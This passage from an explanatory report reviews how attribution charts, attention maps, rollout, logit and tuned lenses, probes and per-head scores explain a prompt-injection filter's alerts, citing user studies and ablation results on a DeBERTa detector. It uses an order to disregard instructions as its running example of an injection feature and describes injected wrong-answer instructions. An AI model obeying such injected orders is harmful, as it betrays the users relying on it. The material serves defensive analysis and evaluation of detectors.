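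Their remedy comes from house valuation, where appraisers take a comparable house with a known price and adjust for each difference. If a thousand extra square feet are worth $70,000 and a grade of build quality is worth $30,000, a house that is a thousand square feet larger but one grade worse should cost $40,000 more than the comparable. Fixed rates are too crude when a feature's effect on the model's prediction is not constant, so Zhang and colleagues move from the comparable to the current case in small steps, using the model's prediction at each step. They report that people estimated values more accurately with these stepwise adjustments than with unadjusted examples or fixed rates. The task was to estimate a price, though, and it is less clear how well the method would suit a filter that reads free text.

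If an interface shows three similar past prompts that turned out to be attacks, they are some evidence that the current prompt is also an attack, but only if the interface would also have shown similar prompts that turned out to be harmless. The source of the outcomes also matters. If they are the filter's own past decisions and nobody checked them, three matching examples show that the filter is consistent, but it may be making the same mistake each time.

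### An experiment on over-interpretation

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested how often people go beyond an explanation's scope. They recruited 200 people in the United Kingdom through Prolific and showed them explanations of a model that predicted the risk of a chronic disease from seven measurements. Of the participants, 79% had little or no knowledge of machine learning.

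For half of the participants, the model was a small decision tree, and for the rest it was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs. Both are simple enough to explain exactly, and none of the explanations misrepresented the model, so any mistakes came from how people read the explanations.

Each participant saw four kinds of explanation: the model's full structure, a counterfactual, a chart of how important each feature is to the model overall, and a map of how the prediction changes as two features vary. For each one, they judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The first was about information in the display, and the second was about something related that could not be determined from it. For the importance chart, the second statement was that raising a person's body mass index and insulin would raise the predicted risk. The chart shows how much a feature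 matters but not in which direction, so the right answer was "cannot infer".

When the display gave the information needed to judge a statement, 85% of participants were right about the two-feature map, 68% about the importance chart, 53% about the counterfactual and 50% about the model's structure. When it didn't, participants did best with the counterfactual, but only 39% were right, compared with 33% expected from guessing among the three options. Participants chose "cannot infer" for an average of 1.9 of the eight statements, although it was the correct answer for four.

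People read the map and the importance chart most accurately, but these were also among the displays they over-interpreted most. Participants who wrongly drew a conclusion from the importance chart or the model's structure were more confident than those who recognized that they couldn't draw one. The difference was not significant for the other two displays.

The ranking of the displays is less certain than the general result. Each kind of explanation needed its own statements, and each participant got only one statement about what the explanation left out, so some of the differences between displays may come from how tricky a particular statement was. But for every kind of explanation, people did better on what it showed than on what it left out, and a single badly worded statement is unlikely to explain that.

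### What nine people assumed

The experiment counted people's mistakes but could not show how they came to make them. To find out, three of the same researchers interviewed nine people for the 2026 paper, spending 70 to 90 minutes with each. The participants had all applied for a credit card and had no training in machine learning. They looked at the score of 31 that a neural network gave Alex, an applicant for a higher credit limit, and at three explanations of that score: a SHAP chart, a counterfactual and a set of one-feature curves.

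The participants saw one explanation at a time and had two minutes to study it. Then they had to say, from that explanation alone, which three features had the biggest impact, whether a given value had helped or hurt Alex, which way the score would move if that value rose, and what Alex could change to reach a score of 50. No single explanation supports all four answers. All nine participants correctly read what each display did show. When the answer wasn't there, they rarely said so and worked one out from assumptions of their own:

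| Explanation | Conclusion it does not support | Participants who drew it |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | Which way the score moves if a value rises | 4 of 9 |
| SHAP chart | What to change for a better score | 3 of 9 |
| Counterfactual | Which features mattered most | 7 of 9 |
| Counterfactual | Whether a current value helped or hurt | 4 of 9 |
| One-feature curves | Which features mattered most | 9 of 9 |
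| One-feature curves | Whether a current value helped or hurt | 6 of 9 |
| One-feature curves | That the same trends hold for other applicants | 9 of 9 |

The assumptions were understandable. One participant reasoned that three features had negative bars, so their values must be too low and Alex should raise them. But in a linear model, a feature's share is its weight times its value's distance from the average, so a negative bar can mean too little of something that raises the score or too much of something that lowers it. The chart looks the same in both cases, and in the second, raising the value would lower the score further.

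Next, the researchers put all three explanations, which together contained every answer, on one dashboard. This did not reliably correct the mistakes. People tended to keep using their favorite explanation for everything. One participant, who had ranked the features by their curves, saw that the SHAP chart roughly matched this ranking and took the match as proof that curves show importance. Another found the SHAP chart confusing and ignored it.

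Finally, the participants could ask a chatbot questions, and it replied with a suitable explanation. It gave them the right information, but many still misunderstood the explanation they had started with. One participant read the SHAP chart and still said, "I would rather use ICE to find the information". The chatbot had not told them why the ICE curves couldn't provide it. The researchers later built a version that does and tested it on 316 people.

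Nine lay people are too few to estimate how common any of these mistakes is, and none of them was an operator. The questions also made errors more likely, because someone who hears "Which three features had the biggest impact?" will assume that the display contains the answer. Analysts face similar pressure, however, because they have to close the alert whether or not the display contains what they need. Technical training may not prevent these mistakes either, since Xuan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which data scientists misread or misused such tools.

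### Leaky explanations

Xuan and colleagues call explanations that invite this kind of error "leaky". They took the word from software development, where an abstraction is leaky if programmers can't use it properly without knowing about the complicated machinery it is supposed to hide. Every explanation hides details of how it was made. It becomes leaky when a person needs one of those details to tell whether a conclusion is valid, and guesses at it instead.

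Whether an explanation leaks therefore depends on the question. An analyst can see from the SHAP chart which feature contributed more to the score of 0.70 without having heard of Shapley values. But to work out what the score would be without the order to disregard instructions, the analyst needs to know that 0.35 is an average of 0.20 and 0.50, which the chart doesn't show. The analyst may then wrongly conclude that removing the order would lower the score by 0.35, even though the explanation is faithful, with both shares computed correctly, and the analyst has read the bars correctly.

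This makes the fault hard to fix by adding detail. A SHAP chart with a bar for the interaction would help with this question, but twenty features form 190 pairs, and the analyst has a couple of minutes. It seems more practical to state the limit under the chart, where people tend to read too much into the bars, with a line such as "These bars do not show what would happen if you removed a feature."

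### When two methods disagree

An operator may also see two attribution charts that conflict even though both programs work perfectly, for example after the company adds a second monitoring product. In the open alert, LIME might give almost no weight to the copy of the prompt with neither feature, because that copy differs most from the original. Its linear model would then fit the other three scores, with coefficients of 0.50 for the order to disregard instructions and 0.40 for the new account. SHAP gives 0.35 and 0.25. LIME's bars here show how much the score would drop if each feature were removed from this prompt, while SHAP's show each feature's effect averaged over the orders in which the features can be added.

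Two versions of SHAP can disagree as well, because a filter can't run on a prompt with a missing feature and something has to stand in for it. Suppose a different filter looks only at whether a prompt contains a link, and gives 0.80 if it does and 0.20 if not. In the reference data half of the prompts contain a link, and these are exactly the ones from new accounts. The base value is 0.50. A prompt with a link arrives from a new account:

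| How SHAP fills in a missing feature | Share of the link | Share of the new account |
|---|---|---|
| From all prompts, ignoring how features go together | 0.30 | 0 |
| From prompts that match the known features | 0.15 | 0.15 |

In the lower row, the new account gets credit because a link can be inferred from the account being new. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree only when the features are independent. The filter ignores account age, so the upper row is the better guide for an analyst who wants to know whether the filter uses it. But computing that row requires SHAP to score links from old accounts, which never occur in the data, and a real filter may give strange results on inputs absent from its training data.

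These examples match the two main sources of disagreement that *GRANITE* (2026) takes from earlier research. Methods differ in how they treat interactions and in how they treat features that go together. *GRANITE* proposes grouping the cases so that the methods agree within each group. The support team's filter would then have one chart for prompts that contain an order to disregard instructions, where a new account adds 0.40, and another for the rest, where it adds 0.10.

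Explanation methods often disagree in practice. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often encountered such disagreement. They then compared six attribution methods on four datasets. On news articles, where each word is a feature, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top eleven words in the same position. This is a strict test, because two lists with the same words shifted by one place would score zero. On images, where the features were larger patches, LIME and a version of SHAP ranked the patches very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90.

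Krishna and colleagues also showed conflicting charts to 25 researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on. A third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and about another third concerned which chart better matched their intuition. People who choose by intuition pick the more plausible chart, which may be the less faithful one. Of the 14 who had met such conflicts at work, seven followed a personal rule of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful.

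Researchers differ on what it means when explanation methods conflict. Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes little sense to ask which method is correct, because the methods rest on different assumptions about what a missing feature is. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) also traces disagreement more to differences in how methods measure effects than to differences in quality, but certain methods fail to give adequate attributions in some of the situations it simulates. *XALIGN* (2026) treats disagreement as a source of insight into the model. That may be true for a builder, who can look for an interaction or for correlated features, but an analyst with two minutes for each alert can't do much with it.

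One data scientist interviewed by Krishna and colleagues had seen two methods explain the same loan prediction. One method counted a bankruptcy towards refusing the loan, and the other counted it against refusing. The data scientist said that the prediction could be trusted with the first explanation but not with the second. This is a mistake that operators could easily make too. The prediction is the same in both cases, so its correctness can't depend on which explanation is shown. Conflicting explanations don't show that an alert is false, or even that the filter is unsure. Agreement also proves little, since two methods may share the same unrealistic assumption.

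*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) examines models that make the same predictions but differ in their attributions. If the builder replaces the filter with another type of model, the highlighted words may therefore change even though the alerts do not.

If the charts conflict, at least one of them doesn't answer the analyst's question. To find out what the filter would do without the order to disregard instructions, the analyst can delete the order and rescore the prompt. The new score is 0.20, which answers the question for this prompt. Neither chart can show whether the user is attacking the chatbot, so it is better to examine the text and the account's history for that. If the team suspects a fault in the filter, it should send the builder the rescored prompt and both charts, with the names of the methods that produced them.

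## How are layer- and head-level views made?

A program computes SHAP or LIME bars by changing the filter's inputs and recording the resulting scores. Other displays use numbers from inside the model. They may show a heat map for each attention head, or a curve of how the score built up from one layer to the next. Researchers developed most of these displays for transformers, the kind of neural network behind chatbots and many of the filters that screen their prompts.

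### How a transformer turns text into a score

A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. Text classifiers usually add a special token at the front, here called the summary token. The classifier adds information from the rest of the text to this token's vector, then computes the score from it.

The vectors pass through a series of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block then processes each position separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how each head and block reads from a running internal state, called the residual stream, computes a vector, and adds it to that state rather than overwriting it.

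A head's output depends on where it gets information and what it passes on. The head computes a "query" vector for each receiving position and a "key" vector for each source position. *AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains that the better a query and a key match, the higher the attention weight between the two positions. The weights for one receiving position sum to 1. The head then multiplies each source position's content vector by that position's weight and adds up the results.

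After the last layer comes the final projection. The classifier multiplies the summary token's vector by a set of learned weights for each class, which gives one number per class, called a logit. With two classes, only the difference *d* between the attack logit and the harmless logit matters:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)).

A difference of 0 gives a score of 0.50, and a difference of 0.85 gives 0.70.

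The final state is a sum and the projection is linear, so *d* is also a sum, with one term for each part of the network. Suppose the support team switches to a tiny transformer with two layers that reads only the text of a prompt. (The numbers are invented.) For one alert, the terms might be:

| Part of the model | Adds to *d* | Running total | Score if the model stopped here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | −1.50 | −1.50 | 0.18 |
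| Layer 1, attention heads | +0.60 | −0.90 | 0.29 |
| Layer 1, feed-forward block | +0.20 | −0.70 | 0.33 |
| Layer 2, attention heads | +1.30 | +0.60 | 0.65 |
| Layer 2, feed-forward block | +0.25 | +0.85 | 0.70 |

Researchers call the "adds to *d*" column direct logit attribution. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents it as a way to isolate the contribution of a single layer or head.

Real models also rescale the state at various points, a step called normalisation. BERT, a widely used family of text models, does this after every addition. An early layer's contribution therefore changes in size before it reaches the end, so the sum holds only approximately.

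Later parts can also erase what earlier parts wrote. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) demonstrates this in a four-layer transformer. If a head in layer 1 adds 2 to *d* and a head in layer 2 subtracts it, direct logit attribution shows two large contributions, even though they cancel out in the final state.

### Attention maps

An attention map is a grid of one head's weights, with receiving positions down the side and source positions across the top. A value of 0.8 in the summary token's row under a word means that 80% of the head's attention for that token goes to the word's position.

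The attention weight on the map doesn't measure how much a word changed the state, because it leaves out the content vectors. Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its attention to the first token, whose content vector has a length of 0.1, and 0.2 to the word "ignore", whose content vector has a length of 2. The first token contributes a vector of length 0.08 and "ignore" one of length 0.40. The map makes the first token look four times as important as "ignore", although its contribution is only a fifth as large.

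Yeh and colleagues found that many heads in GPT-2, an early text generator, direct most of their attention to the first token, especially in later layers. They cite earlier work which suggests that heads do this when the pattern they respond to is absent from the text. Their tool lets users hide the first token, but it doesn't display content vectors, and they write that it is not clear how to do so. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) argues that attention weights alone are not faithful to a model's decisions, because the other parts of each layer can considerably change how information mixes.

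There are also far too many weights to read. A prompt of 50 tokens gives each head a grid of 2,500 weights, so a model with 144 heads has 360,000. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) describes a tool with three views: a single head, all heads in all layers, and the query and key numbers behind a particular weight. Other tools average the heads of a layer. If one head out of twelve puts all its attention on "ignore" and the others put none there, the average is 0.08, and an analyst would probably overlook it.

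Researchers have long disputed whether attention weights explain a prediction at all, but engineers still use them widely for debugging.

### Attention rollout

In maps of later layers, a high weight on a position is not necessarily a high weight on the word at that position. By layer 12, for example, the vector at the position of "ignore" contains information from many other words. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the original words.

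Rollout first averages the heads in each layer. It then mixes the averaged grid half and half with a grid in which every position attends only to itself, because each position also keeps its old state. Finally, it multiplies the grids of all layers together. Take two layers and two positions, the summary token and "ignore":

| | Weight on summary token | Weight on "ignore" | After mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
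| Layer 1, row of summary token | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 and 0.40 |
| Layer 1, row of "ignore" | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 and 0.80 |
| Layer 2, row of summary token | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.95 and 0.05 |

Information from "ignore" can move to the summary token in layer 1 and stay there in layer 2, a path with weight 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38. It can also stay in place in layer 1 and move in layer 2, a path with weight 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04. Rollout adds the two weights and gives "ignore" 0.42, whereas the layer 2 map gives it 0.10.

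Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer model that predicted whether a sentence needed a singular or plural verb. They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. They then ranked the words by this change and by attention, and compared the two rankings on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The last layer's raw attention scored 0.29 on average, and rollout scored 0.71.

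That promising result did not carry over to a second task. Abnar and Zuidema also compared attention with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word's vector. Agreement between rollout and the gradients was 0.54 on the verb model, but only 0.13 on a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. They checked only 100 reviews, but judging the tone of a review is closer to what a prompt filter does than choosing a verb form.

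Rollout's assumptions may explain some of this. Its half-and-half mix treats the old state and the incoming information as equally influential in every layer, and rollout leaves out the content vectors and feed-forward blocks. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a summary of how attention spreads information, not as a record of how the internal states evolve. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that rollout estimates how much each part of the input feeds into the summary token, regardless of which class has the highest logit. A value of 0.42 for "ignore" therefore doesn't show whether the word pushed the score up or down.

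*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) replaces the attention weights with a measure that includes the content vectors. The method, called ALTI, gives a token a larger share of a layer's output the closer the vector it contributes is to the whole output. It then multiplies these shares across layers, as rollout does. In tests on three text models, deleting the words that ALTI ranked highest changed the predictions more than deleting those ranked highest by the other methods tested.

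### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens applies the final projection to the state after a middle layer, as if the remaining layers added nothing. The last column of the table for the two-layer filter shows the lens's values, 0.33 after layer 1 and 0.70 at the end.

*interpreting GPT* (2020), a blog post by nostalgebraist, introduced the logit lens. GPT-2 predicts the next word of a text, and the lens gives a guess at that word for every layer. The guesses often began as nonsense, turned into words of roughly the right kind, and settled near the final answer well before the last layer. In one test the model had to repeat the unusual word "plasma" from earlier in the text. It did so correctly, but the lens showed the word only in the last few layers. Until then, the model must have carried some information about the word in a form that the lens couldn't pick up. So if the curve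 for a prompt stays at 0.1 until layer 10 and then jumps, the first nine layers may still have registered something suspicious.

The final projection was fitted to the states of the last layer, and earlier layers may represent the same information differently. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens fails on several models. On two of them, the top guess in more than half of the layers was often the last word the model had read. On another, the lens systematically favoured certain words until the very end of the network. A lens on a prompt filter could likewise favour "attack" in the middle layers for every prompt.

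Belrose and colleagues therefore add a learned correction for each layer. If *h* is the state after the layer,

tuned lens(*h*) = logit lens(*Ah* + *b*),

where the matrix *A* and the vector *b* translate the state into the form that the final projection expects. They fit *A* and *b* so that the result matches the model's final output as closely as possible. They don't use the correct answers, because a correction fitted to those might learn things that the model itself never uses. A tuned-lens reading of 0.6 after layer 4 thus means that the final score is likely to be around 0.6, judging from the state at that point. It is a forecast of what the model will output, and the model may be wrong.

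Belrose and colleagues tested whether the lens relies on the same information as the model by erasing individual directions from the internal state. At one layer of a medium-sized language model, the directions that most influenced the lens's output also tended to most influence the model's, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

They also tried to detect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to a model in its input. They gave a language model nine sets of multiple-choice questions, with and without an added instruction to give a wrong answer, and recorded the lens readings at every layer. A program that had seen only normal readings then flagged unusual ones. On five of the nine sets, it separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly. But a simpler method, which measures how unusual the state of one middle layer is, did equally well on those five, clearly better on two others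 and clearly worse on one. All the attacks followed a single template. The experiment suggests that injected instructions leave a trace inside a model, but the program found it by comparing many numbers, and an analyst might not see it in a curve.

Both lenses suit models that normalise the state before each part processes it, as most large language models do. BERT and its relatives normalise the state after adding each part's output to it, so a lens needs to be tested separately on filters of that type.

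### Probes

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal states to predict a chosen property. The support team's builder might train one on the states after layer 4 to predict whether a prompt is in Portuguese. Training a probe at each layer gives an accuracy for each, which measures how well a simple classifier can recover the property from that layer's states.

Like the filter's overall accuracy, this figure means little when the property is rare. If 2% of prompts are in Portuguese, a probe that always outputs "not Portuguese" is right 98% of the time.

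Even an excellent probe doesn't show that the filter uses the property. The Bau Lab, a research group, points out that a probe's results may not reflect how the model performs its original task. To find out whether Portuguese affects the score, the builder would have to remove that information from the state and see whether the score changes. The lab also notes that each probe needs a predefined set of labels, so the builder must think of the property in advance. If the filter has learned to react to signature lines, a probe for language won't reveal it.

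### A score for every head

In September 2026, Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi proposed a score that, unlike these displays, identifies the heads that pushed a particular prompt towards "attack" and combines that with how much each head matters. They applied it to a publicly available prompt-injection detector that is very similar to the support team's filter. The detector is a version of DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, with 12 layers and two output classes, injection and benign.

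For head *h* in layer *k*, the score is

*S* = direction × head share × layer weight.

A head's direction is its direct logit attribution, which is positive if the head's output pushes towards injection and negative if it pushes towards benign.

Head share measures how much of the layer's attention output comes from this head. Bouger and colleagues take the formula from ALTI, which its inventors built for comparing tokens. If *z* is the head's output and *r* is the combined output of all heads in the layer, the head's closeness is

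size of *r* − distance between *z* and *r*,

or zero if this is negative. Size here means the sum of the absolute values in a vector, and distance is the size of the difference between two vectors. The share is the head's closeness divided by the total closeness of all heads in the layer.

Layer weight similarly measures how much a layer's attention output contributes to the running state, relative to other layers. The weights of all layers sum to 1.

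Suppose vectors have only two numbers. The first is the push towards injection, and the second stands for everything else that the state records. A layer with a weight of 0.2 has two heads, and a display adds up their scores:

| | Head P adds | Head Q adds | Both together | Head shares | Scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, opposing heads | (4, 10) | (−4, 10) | (0, 20) | 0.5 and 0.5 | +0.4 and −0.4 | 0 |
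| Idle heads | (0, 10) | (0, 10) | (0, 20) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

In the upper row, the combined output has a size of 20 and each head is 14 away from it, so each has a closeness of 6 and a share of one half. P's score is 4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. In the lower row, the heads do nothing to separate injection from benign.

The sum is zero in both rows, and the later layers receive exactly the same state, so the prompt gets the same final score. But if an attacker found a wording that stopped P from contributing, the opposing pair would push by 4 towards benign, while the idle pair would still contribute nothing. Bouger and colleagues write that a total near zero indicates opposing influences that compensate for each other, but idle heads produce the same total. To distinguish the two cases, a display has to show the positive and negative scores separately, here 0.4 and 0.4 against 0 and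 0. Bouger and colleagues plot both when they follow the score through the layers.

The cut-off at zero in the closeness formula can cause a worse error. If Q instead adds (−4, 1), the two heads together add (0, 11). Q's distance from this total is 14, which is more than the total's size of 11, so the cut-off makes Q's share zero and P's share one. The layer's scores then sum to 4 × 1 × 0.2 = +0.8, which indicates a clear push towards injection, although the heads' direct effects on the output still cancel exactly. How often this happens in real states, which have hundreds of dimensions, is an open question.

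The score also covers only attention heads, although the feed-forward blocks add to the state as well. The published formula goes straight from the final state to the logits, but DeBERTa's source code first passes the first token's state through another layer of weights and a non-linear function. Hugging Face's *DeBERTa-v2* documentation also lists a non-linear function at this step. If the calculation left this step out too, "direction" is only a rough guide to how a head affects the model's final score.

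### What the scores looked like

Bouger and colleagues ran the detector on about 30,000 prompts, sorted the prompts into the four outcomes, and added up the head scores for each one. A third of the prompts were attacks, and four language models had helped to label the set.

The totals for caught attacks formed a single cluster. The totals for errors were more spread out and more extreme, with false alarms at the high end and missed attacks at the low end. False alarms scored high, as expected, because the detector classified them as attacks, but they also tended to score above the usual range.

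Correctly passed prompts formed three clusters: long, structured prompts (median 366 words), ordinary instructions (median 53), and mostly very short tasks (median 19). Bouger and colleagues suggest that the detector reaches a benign decision in several ways. Because the prompts differ in length, an analyst also can't sensibly compare the total for a one-line question with the total for a two-page document.

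Through most of the network, the pushes towards the injection and benign labels grew gradually and offset each other. Errors stood out in the last layers, where the push towards injection rose abruptly for false alarms and the push towards benign rose for missed attacks.

A few heads carried most of the signal, mainly in layers 10 and 11. (The count starts at 0, so layer 11 is the last.) For each outcome, Bouger and colleagues list the three heads with the strongest average positive scores and the three with the strongest average negative ones. Head 6 of layer 11 comes first in all four positive lists, although for caught attacks it ties with another head:

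| Outcome | Average positive score of head 6, layer 11 | Average negative score |
|---|---|---|
| Caught attack | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| Harmless prompt, passed | 0.06 | −0.04 |
| False alarm | 0.13 | not in the top three |
| Missed attack | 0.07 | −0.06 |

The same head can appear in both lists because it pushes towards injection on some prompts and towards benign on others, so a display that labelled it "the injection head" would be misleading. Its positive scores average higher for missed attacks and harmless prompts than for caught attacks, so a high score doesn't identify the outcome. The gap between 0.03 for caught attacks and 0.13 for false alarms might help an analyst assess an alert, but Bouger and colleagues report only averages and did not test whether the score can distinguish the two.

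The main limitation they name is that the direction term projects every layer's output onto the last layer's logits, although middle layers represent information differently. The tuned lens addresses this weakness, and they suggest adding a learned correction for each layer. The problem also affects their finding about depth. If the projection works well for late layers and poorly for early ones, the signal will seem to be concentrated in the late layers even if the early ones contributed a good deal.

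### What happened when the researchers removed heads

A head's high score is a calculation that can be tested by ablation, which means removing the head and running the model again. Bouger and colleagues removed six heads at a time, choosing those that ranked highest for caught attacks or for correctly passed prompts. They ranked the heads separately by the combined score, by direction alone and by share alone.

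They measured the damage with F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alerts that are correct. The intact detector scored about 0.912.

| Heads chosen for | Ranked by | Drop in F1 | Change in attacks caught | Change in harmless prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caught attacks | Combined score | 0.014 | −257 | +50 |
| Caught attacks | Direction alone | 0.009 | −161 | +32 |
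| Caught attacks | Share alone | 0.007 | −117 | +8 |
| Harmless prompts, passed | Combined score | 0.009 | −138 | −9 |
| Harmless prompts, passed | Direction alone | 0.015 | −273 | +47 |
| Harmless prompts, passed | Share alone | 0.009 | −130 | −8 |

Bouger and colleagues conclude that the combined score identifies the most critical heads because it causes the largest drop in performance, but this is true only of the heads chosen for caught attacks. For those chosen for correctly passed prompts, direction alone caused a larger drop, and the combined score did no better than share alone.

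The last two columns give another reason for doubt. If some heads are responsible for passing harmless prompts, removing them should cause more false alarms. With the combined score, removing them made the detector pass only 9 fewer of roughly 20,000 harmless prompts but miss 138 more attacks. With direction alone, the detector passed 47 more harmless prompts than before. These heads evidently matter more for catching attacks than for passing harmless prompts, the outcome the researchers chose them for.

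All the effects are small. Even the worst removal made the detector miss only 273 more of the roughly 10,000 attacks in the set. Bouger and colleagues think that other heads compensate for the missing ones and that the detector may be larger than its task requires. This is plausible, and they cite earlier work in which other models lost many heads with little harm, but they leave the idea for future research.

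Bouger and colleagues report no control with randomly chosen heads. The detector has well over a hundred heads, and removing any six might do some damage. A drop of 0.014 in F1 would be good evidence that the combined score picks out heads that matter if removing six random heads typically lowered F1 by 0.001, but if it lowered F1 by 0.012, the selected heads would matter little more than random ones. The results also depend on how the heads were removed, which the paper doesn't specify. Setting a head's output to zero can give later layers inputs unlike any in training, and this alone may make the model fail. Replacing the output with its average over many prompts would reduce this risk.

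## What can an operator infer from layers and heads?

Researchers can remove a head and run the model again to learn what the head contributes, but an analyst with an open alert usually can't. With a couple of minutes to read a heat map or a curve, the analyst may draw any of four conclusions: the model attended to this word, this word caused the decision, this head does a particular job, or this pattern means that the model is wrong. Each conclusion needs different evidence, and most displays supply very little of it.

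### "The model looked at this word"

If one head's attention map shows 0.8 for "ignore", the analyst can conclude only that this head gave that position most of its weight. To conclude that the model as a whole attended to the word, the analyst would also need the other heads' maps, the content vectors and a trace back to the original words.

Some displays simplify further. The one in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025) highlights words in the abstracts of medical articles, using attention weights from only the last layer, averaged over all heads. A highlight therefore means only that the word had a high average weight in that layer, which is much less than most readers would assume.

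Analysts might check a map by seeing whether it highlights a sensible place. Researchers can test this on medical images because experts can mark where the disease is. In *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging*, Chung, Won and colleagues (2025) trained transformers that process image patches much as a text model processes words. They used four sets of images, and experts drew a box around the diseased area in 50 images from each. A map scored a hit if its brightest point fell inside the box.

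Hit rates ranged from 18% to 98%, depending on the images and on how the model had started its training. Three of the results show how little a hit or a miss reveals about the classifier:

| Images | How the model started | Correct classifications | Maps that hit the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon polyps | Trained on labelled everyday photos | 99.7% | 36% |
| Colon polyps | Trained to reconstruct everyday photos | 99.6% | 96% |
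| Inflamed oesophagus | From scratch | 69% | 98% |

The two polyp models are almost equally accurate, but one model's maps usually miss the polyp. The oesophagus model has excellent maps but is wrong on nearly a third of the images. Chung and colleagues point out that the experts' boxes in that set are large, which makes a hit easy. They also warn that comparison with experts can favour the wrong explanation method, because a model may rely on a cue that no expert would mark. A hit shows that the map is plausible, but it doesn't show that the model used the diseased area.

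### "This word caused the decision"

A word caused the decision if the score would have been different without it, so an analyst has to change the text and rescore it to find out. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes two checks on whether an explanation is faithful, and an attention map doesn't include the results of either. Removing the parts that the explanation marks as important should change the result substantially, and removing the parts that it marks as unimportant should change it very little.

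For a while, many researchers read attention maps as explanations. Attention weights often fell on sensible words, and some heads seemed to follow grammar, for example by linking a verb to its object. Three papers from 2019 started a dispute over this practice. All three mainly studied recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with other measures of a word's importance, such as gradients, and often found little relation. They also replaced a trained model's attention weights with very different ones and got nearly the same prediction. If a filter gives a prompt the same score whether most of the attention weight is on "ignore" or on "please", an attention map that highlights "ignore" is hard to accept as an explanation of the score.

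Serrano and Smith, in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set some of the attention weights in trained text classifiers to zero and checked whether the decision changed. High weights did matter more in some respects, but in many cases gradients predicted the effect of removing a weight better than its size did. They concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance and far from fail-safe.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had picked new weights separately for each text, whereas a real model computes its weights with parts trained together with the rest of the model. So they trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention, which sometimes worked. But when they gave the resulting weights to a simpler model as a fixed guide to the words, that model did worse than with the original weights, so the original weights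 had captured something useful. They also found that on some tasks, models that weighted all words equally did about as well as ordinary models, so attention could hardly explain anything on those tasks.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. Jain and Wallace showed that an attention map need not be the only possible account of a prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that this doesn't make the map meaningless, since a model may well use one pattern even if another would have produced the same prediction. Serrano and Smith's result is probably more damaging for an analyst, because it concerns what happens to the decision when a particular attention weight is removed.

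Kadem and Zheng review the dispute and argue against either dismissing attention maps entirely or accepting them uncritically. They consider the maps useful for forming hypotheses to test, but hold that only an intervention can establish what drives the output. That seems a fair summary of the evidence.

### Why a map can be uninformative even when the model works

The 2019 experiments did not settle whether training tends to produce readable attention maps. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied this question on a task simple enough to analyze with mathematical proofs. The model reads a row of brackets of different types and must supply the next one. For example, the only closing bracket allowed after "[()" is "]". A person would look for the last unmatched opening bracket, and a readable attention map would highlight exactly that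 bracket.

Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can solve the bracket task for rows of any length while giving every earlier position the same attention weight. It works because matched pairs of brackets can cancel out when the head adds up the content vectors, and the feed-forward block can then compute the answer from what remains. Such a model's attention map is uniformly grey, even though the model handles the brackets perfectly. They also prove that two transformers that behave differently can contain an identical weight matrix, so an operator can't determine what the whole model does from a single matrix.

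Ordinary training also produced many different maps, depending on the random numbers it started from. Most models with at least 97% accuracy lacked the readable pattern. For one test row, Wen and colleagues found that the maps of separately trained models differed by about 2.2 on average, compared with 2.85 for maps filled with random weights.

The proofs concern attention maps that are uninformative. Wen and colleagues base their separate claim, that a neat-looking map can mislead, on experiments. They accept that readable patterns can emerge and that studies of a complete mechanism can succeed. The bracket task is also far simpler than screening prompts. But if attention can be uninformative on a task with a single clear rule, an analyst can't assume it will be informative on free text.

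Deleting a word and rescoring the prompt is still a better test than inspecting layers and heads. If a prompt contains two phrases that would each trigger an alert alone, the analyst also has to delete both together.

### "This head does this job"

A vendor might label a head "detects orders to disregard instructions". To justify the label, the vendor would have to show that removing the head harms detection of these orders, that it harms other tasks much less, and that removing random heads does not do similar harm. Labels based on looking at a head's attention map lack this evidence.

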